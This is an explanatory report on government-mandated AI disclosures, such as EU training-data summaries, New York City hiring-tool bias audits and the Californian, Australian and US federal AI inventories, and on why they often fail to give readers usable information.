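# Why mandated AI disclosures often fail to produce usable information

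## What are AI disclosures, and what would make one usable?

An AI disclosure is a published or filed account of an AI system by the organisation that builds or uses it. It may cover the system's purpose, its training data, its test results and the harm it could do. Researchers and companies began writing these accounts voluntarily in the late 2010s, and governments later began to require them. A disclosure mandate is a law or binding government policy that requires such an account, and the filer is the company or public body that has to comply. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the US federal government, California and New York City each have at least one mandate in force. The broad purpose is to let outsiders check a system, choose between systems or object to one, but much of what filers publish does not allow this.

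The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they trained each model on. One example is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. Suppose the publisher of a small newspaper wants to learn from it whether OpenAI trained on the newspaper's website. In one field, companies must summarize the most relevant domain names they crawled, meaning copied in bulk with an automated program. OpenAI listed kinds of site instead of domain names: technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, "community and general-interest sites" and region-specific portals. The newspaper's website may be one of the general-interest sites, but the publisher cannot tell from the seven-page summary.

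The publisher is one of the form's intended readers, since the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists copyright holders first among the people the summary should help. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI's answer falls short of the requirement, because the Commission's wording is inconsistent. A footnote in the notice calls for a list of domain names, in the form "example.com", covering the top 10% by amount of content, while the main text calls for the same information "in a summarised narrative form". The European Commission's *General FAQ* also calls for a list. The Commission recommends that companies answer rightsholders who ask about a domain missing from the summary, but it leaves this to the companies' good faith.

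### The instruments

Model cards came first. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers release a one- to two-page record with each trained model. By then, researchers had found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a problem they discovered only after the software was in use. The proposed card had nine sections, from basic details and intended uses to ethical considerations and caveats. Its core was a breakdown of test results by group, such as by sex, skin type and the two combined.

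Publishing a model card was voluntary, and developers who did could tailor the sections, give only minimal information on training data and withhold proprietary detail. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that users would compare models by their cards, but so much freedom over the contents makes comparison harder. The format still became popular, and *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) attributes much of that popularity to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper also found that developers write more about capabilities than about fairness or user autonomy.

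A model usually reaches the public inside a product, with an interface, filters and connections to other software, and much of the risk arises there. Meta based the system card on this argument, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). A system card describes a whole product or release, including its safeguards and safety tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards for their leading models, and Meta had 22 for the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft issued "transparency notes" instead, and Google favoured model cards. System cards have no standard structure. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to publish some of this material, which they may do in a system card.

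California's *Civil Code section 3111* separately requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post documentation of its training data, including a high-level summary of the datasets. The law firm Davis+Gilbert points out that the statute sets no specific penalty.

Public bodies also make AI disclosures. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers of algorithms in September 2020, and the UK followed in 2021 with a standard form for describing each tool, which it made compulsory for central government departments in 2024 (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*). US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses under a 2020 executive order and a 2022 Act of Congress. Such requirements are still uncommon. In a survey of 36 countries cited in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability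 in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), 35 used AI somewhere in government, three reported mandatory repositories of AI uses and ten had voluntary ones.

The AI Act adds an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit or policing. Published bias audits are the narrowest kind of disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit comparing how the tool treats candidates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to post a summary of the results.

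| Instrument | Who files | What requires it | Status | Who can see it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Any model developer | Nothing in general | Voluntary | Anyone | No penalty |
| System card | Mostly large AI developers | California's frontier AI act, for part of the content | Began voluntary, now partly mandatory | Anyone | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
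| EU training-content summary | Providers of general-purpose AI models | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Mandatory | Anyone, on the provider's website | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California training-data documentation | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Civil Code section 3111 | Mandatory | Anyone, on the developer's website | No specific penalty |
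| EU high-risk database | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | AI Act, Articles 49 and 71 | Mandatory, but the duty does not yet apply | Anyone, except for entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control | Fines under the AI Act once the duty applies |
| UK algorithm register | Central government departments | Government policy | Began voluntary, mandatory since 2024 | Anyone | No fine |
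| US federal inventories | Federal agencies | Executive order and Act of Congress | Mandatory | Anyone, for the published entries | No fine |
| Published bias audit | New York City employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Local Law 144 | Mandatory | Anyone who visits the employer's website | Civil penalty of up to $1,500 per violation |

Companies face penalties, but a government department that leaves a system off its own register risks embarrassment at most. Enforcement can also start late. The EU duty to publish training summaries began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement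 started. One date proves little, but it fits the view of Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) in *Transparency Policies*, a brief on disclosure laws in general, that organisations have many reasons to minimise what they reveal and that disclosure systems need substantial fines and active enforcement.

### From publication to effect

A filing has no effect until someone uses it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies, most of them American and none about AI, and described the steps from publication to result as an "action cycle". A filer publishes information. Someone finds it, understands it and makes a different choice because of it, perhaps by buying another product or lodging a complaint. The filer notices and changes its own conduct. If any step fails, the cycle stops, even when every filer has filed.

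Fung and colleagues also distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. Suppose nutrition labels lead shoppers to buy cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease, which was the reason for requiring them.

Readers can use a disclosure only under three conditions. First, it must help them do something they already want to do, and they must have a choice to make. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. Second, it must fit the way people decide. Los Angeles County puts restaurant grades in the window, where diners are choosing, whereas home buyers are unlikely to work through technical reports on factory pollution. Third, readers must understand it. US employers must provide data sheets on hazardous chemicals at work, and one study found that workers could understand only about 60%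 of the contents.

Similar conditions apply to the filer. Readers' reactions have to affect something the filer cares about, such as sales or reputation, and the filer has to be able to interpret them while it can still respond. Carmakers with design cycles of three to four years could not react quickly when sales of rollover-prone models fell. A cereal maker may blame lost sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers are responding to the disclosed sugar content.

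Of the eight policies that Fung and colleagues rated in detail, only corporate financial reporting and restaurant grades had become a routine part of decisions for both the organizations disclosing information and the people using it. Financial reports are far too complex for most investors, who rely on brokers and analysts to read them. Intermediaries like these, who read disclosures on behalf of others, can also be journalists, researchers, auditors or advocates. They can make a disclosure useful even when the people it affects ignore it. Few borrowers consult the lending data that US banks must publish, but community groups used the data to document racial discrimination and pressed banks to lend more fairly.

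Later evidence on the cycle is moderately encouraging. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* describes a review in which Fung and Kosack selected 16 experimental studies of transparency and development and judged 11 of the initiatives successful. Initiatives were more likely to succeed where people could switch to another provider or where officials were willing to act. The first condition is often missing with government AI, since a benefit claimant, for example, cannot switch to a competing welfare office.

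### Seven tests of a disclosure

In their account of readers, Fung and colleagues assume that accurate information of some value is already public. That assumption is not safe for AI filings, so the first tests must be whether the document exists and whether its contents are complete and true. The later tests come from the reader's half of the cycle. Machine-readability is an addition to the 2007 framework, in which Fung and colleagues stress that people use information only when it is easy to get. For an intermediary with thousands of entries to read, much of the effort is retyping.

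- *Filed at all* means that the document exists wherever a mandate calls for one. A company that launches a general-purpose model in the EU with no training summary fails this test.
- *Findable* means that the intended reader can come upon it in time to use it. A bias audit fails when it sits on a web page that no job applicant would think to visit.
- *Complete* means that it covers what the mandate is meant to reveal. A register entry with an empty box for risks is incomplete.
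- *Accurate* means true and up to date. An entry that still describes a tool as a pilot a year after its full launch is inaccurate.
- *Machine-readable* means that software can collect and process it without a person retyping or interpreting it. A spreadsheet with one labelled column per field passes, and a scanned letter fails.
- *Comparable* means that a reader can set it beside another filer's disclosure, because both use the same units, definitions and scope. Two accuracy scores from different tests are not comparable.
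- *Decision-relevant* means that it can change what a particular reader does next. A list of crawled domains would pass for the newspaper publisher, and a list of kinds of site does not.

A disclosure can be incomplete in two ways. Das and Guha distinguish structural omission, where the schema (the set of fields a disclosure asks for) never requests the information, from reporting omission, where the filer leaves an existing field empty. Peljto and colleagues note, for instance, that the Dutch national standard for algorithm registers has no dedicated field for training data, so a Dutch agency could answer every question in full and still tell readers little about the data its system was trained on. Reminders and fines can fix reporting omissions, but fixing structural omissions requires changing the form.

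Accuracy is the hardest test to apply from outside. The body that writes a register entry usually also uses the system, and Peljto and colleagues observe that no independent check is required. Fung and colleagues saw the same weakness in US pollution reporting, where nobody systematically audited the companies' figures, so nobody could be sure how accurate they were.

Even two filings from the same company can be hard to compare. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems together. In it, OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018. Its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the collection period for crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Both start dates may be right, since they may refer to different things, but neither document contains a definition that would let a reader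 reconcile them.

A filing can also pass most of the tests and still be too complicated to use. The Los Angeles letter grade reduces about a hundred inspection criteria to one character, and Fung and colleagues credit its success partly to that. They think such shortcuts work when experts agree on what to measure and most readers want the same thing. When knowledge is changing fast, or readers have very different uses for the information, they think a simple score confuses people and detailed data for intermediaries works better. AI looks much more like the second case, because experts still dispute how to measure a model's safety and the readers of a single filing may have little in common.

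### Different readers, different needs

A regulator needs enough evidence to tell whether a filer has obeyed the law. A buyer wants to know how well a system does the buyer's kind of task and what it does badly. A person affected by a decision needs to know that an AI system played a part in it and how to contest the outcome. A researcher may need several hundred filings in the same format rather than any single one. Mitchell and colleagues listed seven groups of readers, from machine-learning practitioners to the people a model affects, and hoped that one short model card would serve them all.

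The Commission also intends its training summaries for several groups of readers, namely copyright holders, people whose personal data may be in the training set, companies that build products on the model, researchers and consumers. The summary for GPT-6 Astra serves these groups unevenly. A ChatGPT user can learn that OpenAI may train on conversations and follow a link to the controls to opt out the same day. A company planning a service in Maltese will find that the data have "substantial representation across EU official languages", with no figure for any of them, and will have to test the model itself. A researcher studying the growth of training sets gets a ticked box for more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the form's top range, which has no upper limit. The AI Office can check whether OpenAI completed the template properly, but the Commission has said that it will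 not check whether particular works were used.

Whether a disclosure is usable therefore depends on whom it is for. Nieuwenhuizen, whose research Peljto and colleagues review, interviewed Dutch oversight authorities and watchdog groups about the country's algorithm registers. These groups found the information of limited use, although they are the outside readers best equipped to act on it. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that registers should be written for such intermediaries if their purpose is to hold public bodies to account.

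## Do the organisations that must disclose do so?

Some do, but nobody knows what share. Outsiders can count the disclosures that exist, but they can't count the missing ones without knowing which organisations had to file. That has been hard to establish in New York City, California and Australia, for different reasons.

### New York City: why a missing audit proves nothing

Local Law 144, New York City's bias-audit law, has been in force since July 2023. Employers that use automated employment decision tools must post a bias audit, renew it every year, and notify candidates of the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

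Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs, and applicants see the same upload page at both. One company rejects everyone below a cut-off score, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score the same weight as an interview and a written test, so it does not.

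For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit (5%) and 12 had posted a notice (4%).

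The sample leaned towards professional jobs because most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. They also missed some documents, and two more audits turned up when the researchers emailed the employers through the consumer group Consumer Reports. Even a perfect search would not have shown how many employers broke the law, because some of the seven possible explanations Wright and colleagues give for a missing document are lawful.

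| What the employer may have done | Has it broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one and has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses one and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
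| It has an audit and is withholding it | Yes |
| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the audit summary must be easy to find |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An investigator cannot treat a missing document as a violation without knowing whether the law applies, and only the employer knows that. The term therefore does not imply that the employer broke the law. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate either, because the number of employers that should have filed is unknown.

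Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. Another company said that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for New York jobs. The law may have changed that company's behaviour, but an outsider could not distinguish this from evasion.

There is some evidence that employers also withhold audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The law sets no pass mark, but an unfavourable audit could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Such a case can cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which could in theory reach $547,500 a year. The published results are consistent with withholding. Of 386 ratios comparing a group's success rate with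 that of the most successful group, only nine fell below 0.8, the usual warning level for discrimination in US hiring. Fair tools would produce the same pattern, but some of the auditors thought many tools on the market fall below that level.

A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, took hundreds of hours and found more audits. By November 2024 they had collected 116 audits in 44 reports, but these covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers overwrote the previous year's audit when they posted a new one.

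Only the city could settle these cases by questioning employers, and state auditors found that it rarely tried. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

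Those figures cover the quality of published audits and don't measure how many are missing. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, explains that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 potential violations concerned issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting.

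The department relied mainly on complaints to find companies that had not filed. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know the employer uses one, and the employer may not have provided the notice that should tell them. Complaints also often failed to get through. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

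Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows it to look for violations itself. In its reply to the auditors, the department cited limited resources and wrote that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for better training and better routing of complaints. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

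### California: a zero that nobody checked

California's state agencies must reply even if they have nothing to declare, which removes part of New York's problem. Under a 2023 law, Assembly Bill 302, the California Department of Technology compiles a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems", which assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. For the first edition, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department contacted 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

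The response rate was 97%, but the answer was hard to believe. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news organisation, pointed out that the state's prisons were using COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners on their likelihood of reoffending. In late 2020 the Employment Development Department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters scored claims for fraud, and about 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate. Both agencies had told the technology department that they used no high-risk systems. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing similar government systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

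Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that his department knew only what agencies reported and that agencies had to interpret the law themselves. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers agencies that need help interpreting the statute to their own lawyers. It lists an AI tool that recommends approving or denying benefits as an example of a high-risk system, even when an employee makes the decision. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, two researchers who requested the data behind the first inventory, describe in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026) how they received a single spreadsheet with the word "no" against each agency.

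The second edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, came out in June 2026. The department surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before mainly because it now counted the state university system once instead of 24 times. Four agencies declared eight systems.

| System | Agency | Status | Did it predate the first inventory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, assessment of prisoners' needs | Corrections and Rehabilitation | In use | Yes, by about a decade |
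| California Static Risk Assessment, prediction of rearrest | Corrections and Rehabilitation | In use | Not stated |
| Parole violation and discharge tool | Corrections and Rehabilitation | In use | Not stated |
| Proctorio, remote exam monitoring | California State University | In use | Not stated |
| Turnitin, detection of AI-written essays | California State University | In use | Not stated |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | In use | Thomson Reuters software scored claims in 2020 |
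| Cannabis packaging checker | Cannabis Control | In development | Not stated |
| Custom chatbot for screening job applications | California State University | Discontinued | No, developed in spring 2025 |

KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that COMPAS has been in use for at least ten years, so COMPAS should have been in the first inventory. The fraud software probably should have been too, although in 2025 the employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it was still using the 2020 algorithm. The published entries have no field for the date a system came into use, so a reader cannot tell whether the five systems marked "not stated" should have appeared a year earlier.

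The technology department credited the longer list to closer questioning, including meetings with agencies, but it said it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. These meetings could correct or remove an entry but not uncover a system at an agency that had answered "no". The department also let agencies submit late declarations. Press coverage may have mattered as much as the interviews, since the prisons and the employment department had both featured in the CalMatters report on the first inventory, but the timing alone does not prove this.

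The interviews helped shorten the list. Six agencies withdrew seven systems they had first declared high-risk, and the technology department agreed each time. Most of the published reasons rest on two parts of the definition. The system must materially affect a person and produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps someone decide. Caltrans, the transport department, withdrew two traffic-research tools because they inform broad studies rather than decisions about individuals. The state's stem-cell agency withdrew a cybersecurity product. The Department of Rehabilitation argued that its case-services modelling used only "compilations of data", which the statute excludes.

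Most of these withdrawals look reasonable. But the agencies that answered "yes" had to defend their reading of the law, while about 165 others answered "no" without publishing reasons. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that they believe agencies should have declared. One is an assessment tool that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other predicts which patients on Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes, are at risk or underusing services. The law sets no penalty for failing to declare a system.

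### Australia: a dispute over who had to publish

Australia's federal government required most departments and agencies, through a policy rather than a statute, to post an AI transparency statement by February 2025. The statement is a short account of how they use and govern AI. The policy only encourages "corporate" government entities to post one, and it exempts defence and the intelligence agencies.

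For *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026), Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair of the University of Sydney looked for the statements six months after the deadline. They found no public list of the bodies that had to publish and no central collection of statements, although every agency was supposed to email a link to the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy. They ran automated Google searches, then checked government websites one by one using a list of entities from the Information Commissioner's office.

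In November 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency gave the researchers its own list of 92 bodies, without links, and they understood that the agency regarded all 92 as compliant. One was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which had closed in 2014. The researchers could not find a website or a statement for it, which suggests that nobody had checked the list against the statements.

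The researchers eventually collected 110 statements, some from bodies that had published voluntarily. They found no statement from another 30 bodies that the policy might bind, including the Reserve Bank, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the National Disability Insurance Agency. According to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a summary by ADM+S, the research centre that published the study, the government considered these bodies out of scope. A further 23 bodies had published statements but were not on the government's list, and Weatherall and colleagues thought the policy should bind most of them.

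*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap, based on a separate count. That count started from the official list of non-corporate entities and left out those in defence and intelligence.

| Who counted | When | Bodies counted as bound | Bodies without a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency | November 2025 | 92 | 0 |
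| Weatherall and colleagues | August to November 2025 | No agreed total | 30 that the policy might bind |
| Pan and colleagues | November 2025 | 173 | 72 |
| Digital Transformation Agency | March 2026 | 94 | 0 |

The two research teams' results differ partly because Weatherall and colleagues left out some bodies that a related agency's statement might cover, while Pan and colleagues treated every entity separately. The same websites can therefore produce both the government's figure of full compliance and a count of 72 missing statements.

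In fourteen of the 110 statements, the agency declared that it used no AI, and in five more Weatherall and colleagues could not tell whether it did. The online safety regulator, for instance, wrote that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions". Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, although the government's standard requires it, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI.

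Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the standard. The Treasury wrote that it has no AI that people deal with directly, or that affects them significantly, "without human intervention". That would be true whether the Treasury ran a public chatbot with staff checking its answers or had no public-facing AI at all. Weatherall and colleagues blame the standard, which combines public contact, significant impact and the absence of human review in a single item. IP Australia, the patent and trade mark office, more helpfully disclosed a fully automated trade mark checker that deals directly with the public.

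Pan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 101 statements. These contained an average of 8.2 passages about compliance with regulations, but only 41% defined AI. The statements were short (a median of 498 words) but required roughly a university reading level.

On 31 March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a central register of statements, which Weatherall and colleagues had recommended. It reported that all 94 agencies subject to the standard had published statements and that 20 more had done so voluntarily. Researchers can now start from one page instead of searching nearly 200 websites. The register does less to resolve the dispute over which bodies must publish, because it includes only those that have published. The announcement does not list the bodies the government considers exempt, and the policy sets no penalty for failing to publish.

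Version 2 of the policy, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to keep an internal register of certain AI uses and to assess their impact, but agencies do not have to include either in their public statements.

### Who decides what the rule covers

In New York and California, filers classify their own systems. In Australia, the agency in charge of the policy lists the bodies that must publish, but each body decides whether to report any AI use and how to describe it. Some self-classification is unavoidable, because an employer or agency knows its own software better than any regulator does. Wright and colleagues accept that regulators commonly leave such judgements to the organisations they regulate. Tax authorities can check taxpayers' self-assessments against records from employers and banks, but none of the three AI mandates has a comparable check.

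The definitions make checking harder because they depend on facts that outsiders cannot see, such as whether an employer gives a CV score more weight than an interview. The employer can also change that weighting without changing the software. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. This would bring in some employers who barely look at the score and remove one incentive to rely less on such tools, but an investigator who found a scoring tool in use would know that an audit should exist. Missing EU training-content summaries are also easier to detect, because a model's release is usually public.

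California could also ask for reasons when an agency answers "no". Each of the seven withdrawn systems had a published explanation, about a paragraph long, that a journalist or advocate can dispute. The technology department could start with agencies that have bought scoring software. A contract does not show whether or how an agency uses a system, as Porat told CalMatters, but it would be enough reason to ask.

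Official checking remains rare, and much of the evidence about missing filings has come from students, reporters and university researchers. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies began from lists that such people had made. They can search websites and request records, but they cannot make an employer or agency explain why it filed nothing. New York City's records of its own systems are also incomplete. In 2026 the Comptroller's office found that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, three years after the office criticised the city's "ad hoc" approach to governing them, according to City & State New York (2026).

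## What do government registers tell a reader about each system?

Even when a public body files an entry, readers may learn little from it. How much they learn depends on the schema and how fully the body completes it, and this varies widely even among systems that affect people's rights. An entry from a Dutch city's algorithm register and one from Canada's federal register show how much two filings can differ.

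The Dutch entry covers Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine, software that applies written rules, in this case the articles of welfare law. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), the entry lists the datasets Avola uses and the legal articles it applies, and records that the caseworker has discretion over the final decision. It also covers complaints and freedom of information requests, and records that the city has carried out data protection and fundamental rights assessments. A rejected applicant could learn from the entry that software played a part, which law to check and how to complain.

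Even this entry leaves out a lot. De Troya and colleagues ran interviews, surveys and mapping workshops with eight people from the city, the ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations. The participants helped the researchers identify hazards that they could not have found from the register alone: applicants missing out on benefits, the software's performance worsening, and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The researchers included the last of these even though the city had published its complaints procedure. The study covers one tool in one city, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.

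The Canadian entry covers Fuzzy Search, also known as SSAName3, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined it along with the rest of the register in *Bureaucratic Silences*. According to the entry, the tool scores and ranks records from "multiple different datasets" and draws on 28 personal information banks, the government's official collections of personal records. No other system in the register uses as many. The entry contains almost nothing on what officers do with a match, so a reader cannot tell whether officers can ignore a flag or must carry out a check. A traveller whom officers keep stopping may suspect a false match, but cannot learn from the entry whether anyone reviews matches before acting on them.

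### The US federal inventory

The US federal inventory dates to the 2020 executive order. Each entry describes a "use case", meaning one purpose that AI serves at an agency, so one product can appear many times. Versions of Microsoft's Copilot account for 102 entries in the 2025 edition.

The early inventories were poor. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the inventories of 20 agencies. They had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five agencies had given comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and some had left out required items such as a project's stage. Two had listed things that they later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 correct their inventories. The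 Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained.

Reporting then improved, according to *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* from FedScoop, a federal technology news site. For 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory, put every agency's entries into one file on GitHub. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports that agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

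OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out a fairly detailed schema, with fields for the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits and outputs, its start date, the vendor, the data used to train or evaluate it, and any personal information or demographic variables involved. Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must complete nine more fields covering testing before deployment, an impact assessment, the potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, an appeal process, and consultation with users and the public.

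Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and confirm their identity by matching their faces against a database. The app's entry in DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial viewer of the department's inventory, gives a start date of 20 May 2025 and names the Japanese company NEC as the vendor. NEC's contract is with another part of DHS, Customs and Border Protection, and readers have to look up that agency's separate entry to find out about the training data. The fields for pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment are both marked "in-progress", although ICE was already using the app.

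ICE had also not yet identified the app's potential impacts or finished its monitoring arrangements, FedScoop reported in January 2026. These answers are the most useful part of the entry, because anyone challenging the app can cite the agency's own record that it deployed the tool before finishing the checks. Biometric Update, a trade news site, still considered the disclosure inadequate, arguing that DHS describes its low-risk office tools plainly but gives minimal accounts of its enforcement systems, scattered across its component agencies.

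### What high-impact entries contain on safeguards

Mobile Fortify's entry at least has answers in these fields, while most high-impact entries have none. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tabulation of OMB's file, gives the following counts for the 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
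| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Many of the blanks are allowed, because only fully deployed uses need answers and the 445 include tools that agencies are still developing. Looking at deployed tools alone is a fairer test. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the research institute Brookings, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

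That figure may already be out of date for VA, the largest filer. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using them. Around that date, VA uploaded a new version of its inventory with all nine fields completed for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. OMB's consolidated file may not include the new version, so a reader who relies on that file could wrongly conclude that VA left the fields empty. DHS and the Department of Justice, which have the most high-impact uses after VA, had posted no update when FedScoop checked.

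Even completed entries give limited detail, because eight of the nine fields are multiple-choice or tick-box questions and only the one on potential impacts asks for a description. A VA patient can learn that the department tested a tool that helps doctors review colonoscopies, but not how well the tool performed, because the schema has no field for test results or error rates. Of the 128 entries with an answer in the appeal field, 16 report an established process, but the form also has no field for instructions on using it. The Dutch entry for Avola is more helpful to someone who wants to complain.

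Agencies supply the answers about their own systems, although OMB works with them to review their submissions against the required fields. They can withhold an entry from the public version if publishing it would conflict with the law or government policy, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. AI Analytics counted 24 withheld entries, a small share of the total, and 15 of them were from NASA.

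### The label that decides how much an agency must publish

Agencies must complete the nine extra fields only for high-impact uses, so an agency that removes the high-impact label no longer has to complete them. The agencies apply the label themselves, as California's do. Under President Biden, the equivalent category covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" a decision affecting people's rights or safety. The second Trump administration narrowed it to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for a decision or action.

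Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 editions. Of those with the 2024 label, 175 kept an equivalent one in 2025 and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them machine-learning tools that sort incoming threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 removals by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

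The 2025 file also marks 110 uses as presumed high-impact but found not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. With the tool that sorts threats for the FBI, for example, an agent may make every final decision, but a threat that the software ranks low may get less attention, or get it later.

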